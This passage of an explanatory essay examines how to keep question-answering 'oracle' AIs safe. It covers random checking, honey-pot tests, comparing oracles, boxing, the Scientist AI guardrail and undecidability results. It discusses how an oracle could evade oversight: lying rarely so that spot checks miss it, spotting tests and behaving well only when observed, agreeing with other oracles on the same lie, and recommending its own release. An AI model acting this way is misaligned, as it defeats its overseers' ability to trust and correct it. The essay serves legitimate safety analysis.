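If all 1,000 are correct, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the oracle's answers are wrong. With a true error rate of *r*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.003. The figure hardly depends on how many questions they have asked in total, and Armstrong is right that it would be a good estimate of the oracle's general trustworthiness.

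Random checking is a poor defence against a rare lie. An error rate of 0.3 per cent still allows 3,000 false answers in a million. If the oracle lies only once in those million answers, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance of including the lie. At those odds, with the worked example's values of 10 for an undetected lie and 4 for an honest answer, the oracle does better by lying unless getting caught is worth less than about −6,000 to it. Asking fewer questions helps far more than a harsher penalty, because checking 1,000 of 2,000 answers would catch a single lie half the time.

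Armstrong's condition restricts the oracle to questions that people can solve, which also limits its usefulness. The oracle can save people time, but it can't tell them anything they could never have confirmed. If operators mix in questions that nobody can check, the oracle can lie about those and answer the others honestly, and a perfect record on the checkable questions wouldn't show whether its other answers were true.

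### Tests an oracle can recognise

A honey-pot is a temptation, such as extra computing power or the answer to a question the oracle is working on, left where the oracle is forbidden to go. The operators watch whether the oracle breaks its instructions to get it. Armstrong considers this test important early in an oracle's development and nearly useless once the oracle is superintelligent. He compares it to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which was a worthwhile test only because Adam and Eve were not clever enough to see the trap.

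Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from real use or from one of 13 benchmarks. Given one transcript of each kind, they would rate the test as more test-like over 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers asked the models to make this judgement, so the result doesn't show how often models consider the question unprompted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used models' internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 70% on the same measure for all six models studied. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier may have relied on differences in wording that the models don't use.

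More worryingly, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that some models can tell tests from real use and act differently as a result, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An oracle could do this even if it couldn't always tell the two apart, by behaving well whenever it was in doubt and misbehaving only when it was nearly certain that the situation was real.

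Random checking works much better than honey-pots here. When the operators choose which answers to test only after the oracle has given them, the oracle cannot tell from a question whether its answer will be tested.

### Comparing several oracles

Operators could also ask the same question of several different oracles that cannot communicate. To deceive people without contradicting each other, the oracles would all have to choose the same lie. Armstrong thinks this is unlikely if they differ enough and don't know one another's motives, so telling the truth may be their best choice. He notes that this is a rare case where limiting the information an oracle receives would help.

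The method works poorly with throttling. Two oracles that lie in answer to a yes-or-no question will always agree, because there is only one wrong answer, whereas two that choose at random among 999 wrong answers would seldom agree. Even with longer answers, very capable oracles might settle on the same lie by working out which one the others would find most obvious. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it proves that at least one oracle is wrong, though the operators still have to find out which.

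### Whether an oracle should like its box

*Thinking Inside the Box* also briefly asks whether designers should build an oracle to like being confined. Confinement may wrong an oracle that can suffer, but designers who can shape its motives could make it content, which would also make it safer. Since they are responsible for its preferences whatever they do, they would not necessarily be suppressing a natural wish for freedom. Still, most people would be uneasy about a prisoner whose jailers had made him love his cell. The defence is more convincing if the machine never wanted anything else than if it picked up a human-like desire for freedom from its training and its designers then removed that desire.

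## Whether an oracle is safer than an AI that acts

None of these methods makes an oracle safe on its own, as Armstrong acknowledges in the conclusion of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where he calls the review of them "a generally discouraging exercise". He would physically confine every oracle, but he doesn't think that is enough, and he finds the other methods insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. He still wants research on highly intelligent AI to move towards oracles.

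His reason is that the alternative is worse. He argues that keeping an oracle confined and accurate is "strictly simpler" than making AI safe in general. Putting an AI that acts freely into a box, without changing its goals or intelligence, removes ways it could do harm and adds none. The AI can still say anything it could have said before, but it can no longer run a factory, move money or copy itself to another computer.

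Boxing also makes other precautions more useful. Limiting the length of an AI's messages achieves little if it can act in other ways, and resetting it after each answer achieves little if it has left copies of itself elsewhere. Armstrong expected these methods to improve. Engineers had refined other kinds of control through long practice, but hardly anyone had studied AI safety, so he thought a few good ideas might help a lot.

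### What rival groups could agree on

The companion paper also argues that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each build their own values into an AI that acted for them, and would each consider the others' versions unsafe. But they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong says that even the difference between Hitler and Gandhi doesn't matter for a safe oracle.

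An oracle's designers can leave out a full account of any group's values, which would be very long. Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, as a rough measure of how much this saves. Each extra bit in a specification doubles the number of possible specifications of that length, so 20 extra bits multiply the number by about a million. Armstrong estimates that general safety is many orders of magnitude harder than oracle safety, though he advises against taking the comparison too literally.

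That advice is sensible, because length is a poor guide to difficulty. Chess is hard to play well even though its rules are short, and anyone can copy out a telephone directory even though it is long. Language models have also learned a great deal about human values from text, without anyone writing those values down, but making a system act on what it has learned is harder.

In an online discussion of the argument, a critic pointed out that Hitler and Gandhi could also agree on an AI that obeyed their commands. Armstrong replied that such an AI would not be safe unless it understood what they intended and could extend that understanding to unusual cases. But an accurate oracle also has to understand what the asker meant, so Hitler and Gandhi would agree most fully on what "accurate" means when the question has a yes-or-no answer.

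This objection does not affect the practical argument for an oracle. Rival groups would fight over the goals of an AI that acts, but each would be happy with a copy of the same oracle, so they would have a reason to share safety research. They might still disagree about which questions each other's copies should answer.

### Whether answering questions leads to wider goals

In his 2008 essay "Dreams of Friendliness", four years before the joint paper, Yudkowsky argued that even a question-answering machine needs goals. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes how such goals could be dangerous. If the oracle's goal is to be right, more computing power would help, so it might want to turn all the matter outside its box into computers, killing everyone.

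The first part of this argument is hard to deny, but the last part requires more than a search for correct answers. A pocket calculator also picks out one right answer from many wrong ones, yet it doesn't try to acquire more hardware. To seek resources, a system has to represent its own hardware as part of the world and treat changing the world as one of its options.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested a machine without these features. It would take in data, update a huge table of probabilities and stop, much as a file compressor does. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the machine searched through arbitrary programs for the one that best predicted its data, since that program might contain a self-improving AI. The reader agreed that this could be a problem and restricted the machine to simpler kinds of pattern. Yudkowsky then asked whether it could discover Newton's laws, and said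 that if it couldn't, it fell well short of an oracle. Restricting the search enough to exclude programs with their own goals may therefore make the machine too weak to be useful.

The Scientist AI is a recent attempt to escape this dilemma. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say that an agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it). They want to increase intelligence while limiting goals and affordances.

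In their version, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a separate estimator judges how likely they are to be true. The generator can search widely and even produce self-serving arguments, because nothing it proposes takes effect without the estimator's approval. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system averages their predictions and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. This answers Yudkowsky's point about resources, since a system that doesn't try to reduce its uncertainty has no need for more computers.

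The estimator is a large neural network found through a broad search, its training, and it still has to be free of goals. Fornasiere and colleagues would train it only to explain a fixed set of data, so that nothing in training depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. They illustrate this with a program that sorts items into classes. The program has no preference between the classes if training rewards it only for fitting the observations, but it acquires one if its designers count one class double.

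A theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives conditions under which this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To steer events towards a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose this took 100 particular errors, and a random predictor had an even chance of making each one independently. The chance of making all 100 would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Training would have to favour dangerous predictors enormously, by accident, to offset those odds.

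My numbers would be too generous if the errors were not independent, and a goal would link them.

A single hidden aim inside the network could produce all 100 at once. The theorem therefore depends on its assumptions about training, which must rule out any pressure towards such an aim. Those assumptions are plausible for a system that never receives feedback on the effects of its answers, but nobody has tested them on a predictor as powerful as the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

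Another gap is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the estimator how likely an event would be if the estimator gave a certain answer, and repeating this for different answers, so that it never gains by making its own forecast come true. They acknowledge that checking the accuracy of these hypothetical estimates is still an open problem.

### Whether the specification is really smaller

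In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, Muehlhauser (2012) divided oracles into those with goals and those without. According to LessWrong, he argued that an oracle with goals can affect the world through its answers, so it is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. Its designers would need a complete specification of human values, as they would for a Friendly AI.

Removing an AI's goals doesn't always solve the problem. In Muehlhauser's scheme, an "advisor" works out what people ought to do, which requires the same specification. A "question-answerer" only has to answer the question, but it can be hard to distinguish from an advisor. A "predictor" estimates future data, but it might influence people through its predictions or begin to behave as if it had goals.

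Muehlhauser's requirement for oracles with goals is too strong. An oracle's goals can also be safe if they don't depend on anything its answers change. The counterfactual oracle, for example, is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its designers don't have to describe human values, but such an oracle has no reason to withhold a true answer that would do terrible harm.

Armstrong himself comes close to Muehlhauser's view. When he discusses utility functions in the companion paper, he says the friendliness problem is "not much simpler" for an oracle, although his conclusion calls the oracle's problems "strictly simpler". The two remarks are consistent, since one problem can be only slightly simpler than another, and they also concern different tasks. The first is about a utility function that would provably stop an AI from harming humanity, which requires defining harm whether the AI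 acts through machines or through advice. The second is about confinement and accuracy, which don't require a definition of harm.

"Not much simpler" is much harder to reconcile with "many orders of magnitude", because both can be true only if "safe" means something different in each. An oracle that merely stays in its box and tells the truth may have a short specification, but it would tell a murderer how to make a poison. An oracle that never contributes to harm needs something close to a full account of human values, so the large reduction in complexity applies only to the first kind.

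Critics in the online discussion described how an accurate answer could cause harm. Someone asks how to minimise future human deaths, and the oracle supplies a gene that would sterilise everyone, since people who are never born never die. Defenders of the oracle replied that people would ask about the consequences before acting. The critics answered that any plan has too many consequences to list, and that the oracle can't pick out the important ones unless it understands human values.

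Understanding values is easier than sharing them, though. Operators could ask how many people out of 1,000 would object to a plan after reading a full description of its effects. That is a factual question about people, and a good predictor could answer it without caring about the result. The operators would still need a description that left out nothing important, so this approach reduces the critics' difficulty but doesn't remove it.

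### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no control program can guarantee containment. By their definition, it would have to stop an AI's program whenever running it would harm humans, and allow it to run otherwise. They show that this is impossible by using Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt:

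1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if that finishes, harms humans.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. A perfect test for harm would therefore decide whether *T* halts, which Turing proved that no program can do in every case.

Rice's theorem generalises this to any property of what programs compute, provided some programs have it and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on the same theorem.

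The proof is sound, but it is narrower than the title suggests. It rules out only a test that correctly judges every possible program. Operators could still use a more cautious test that blocks any program it can't prove harmless within an hour. This test would block many harmless programs, so it wouldn't meet the definition of containment, but it wouldn't let a harmful program through if its proofs were correct.

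Designers can also avoid arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard, but they point out that designers can build provably aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. They also want every AI to stop after a finite number of steps. This requirement suits an oracle, which can stop after each answer, better than an AI that manages something continuously.

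Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions could work for a superintelligence. Engineers have proved the safety of programs for tasks such as train scheduling, but an AI that helped end epidemics or poverty would need much more general software and information about the whole world. The researchers also note that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They leave open whether the same practical confidence could ever be reasonable for a superintelligence.

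The theorem applies equally to oracles and acting AIs, but boxing can still make the problem easier. If an oracle can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", its operators can decide in advance whether all three replies would be acceptable, and not ask the question if any wouldn't be. They can do this without predicting what the oracle's program will do. This method doesn't work for long answers, because nobody can consider every possible text in advance.

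### Whether the safety survives use

People build oracles to change things, so they will act on the answers. A forum critic of Armstrong's argument doubted that putting a slower, less intelligent human between the answer and the action would make an oracle much safer. Even an honest oracle may recommend its own release. If a farming company asks how to harvest grain most efficiently, the true answer may be to put the AI in charge of the harvest. A company that refuses may lose business to one that accepts.

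In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents that plan and act for themselves. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that a language model that predicts human text has no goals as a predictor, but that developers can easily give it some through further training or scaffolding (code that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its instructions). The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Anthropic models that reached real organisations' systems in 2026 all had tools to act with. This doesn't refute the claim that an AI is safer inside a box than outside it, but the claim is of little help if developers keep building AIs that act outside one.

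The Scientist AI's designers expect other companies to build agents anyway, and propose using their predictor as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't. The surrounding code blocks the action if the odds of harm rise by more than a set factor. If that factor is two, the code would block an action that raises the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, because the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:98, which is slightly more than double.

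People have to decide which harms a guardrail like this should count and how much extra risk to accept, which brings back some of the values an oracle was supposed to leave out. But a list of specific harms is still much shorter than a complete theory of what is good. The guardrail also has to be fast and cheap enough that companies don't switch it off.

LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, says that its formal safety case covers only the danger of the predictor acquiring hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions itself. To guard against misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only for facts, not for what an agent would do. Otherwise someone could ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make an illegal drug.

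Critics also told Armstrong that a safe oracle would not stop someone else from building a dangerous AI later. He replied that an oracle could help people design a Friendly AI first, which he thought they had little chance of doing in time without help. He also thought an oracle that made predictions would suit people because they are better at correcting errors than at preventing them.

This is a good reply if people keep control of the design, since nobody could check a complete plan for a Friendly AI. They could instead ask the oracle what their own design would do in a particular situation, or have it look for mistakes in a proof. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an even more limited system that reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. It might be possible to build this system safely, but Arbital's contributors can't see how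 to use it to save the world. Bengio and colleagues propose using a much more capable system, the Scientist AI, to help build superintelligent AI more safely. They consider this task particularly dangerous to give to agents.
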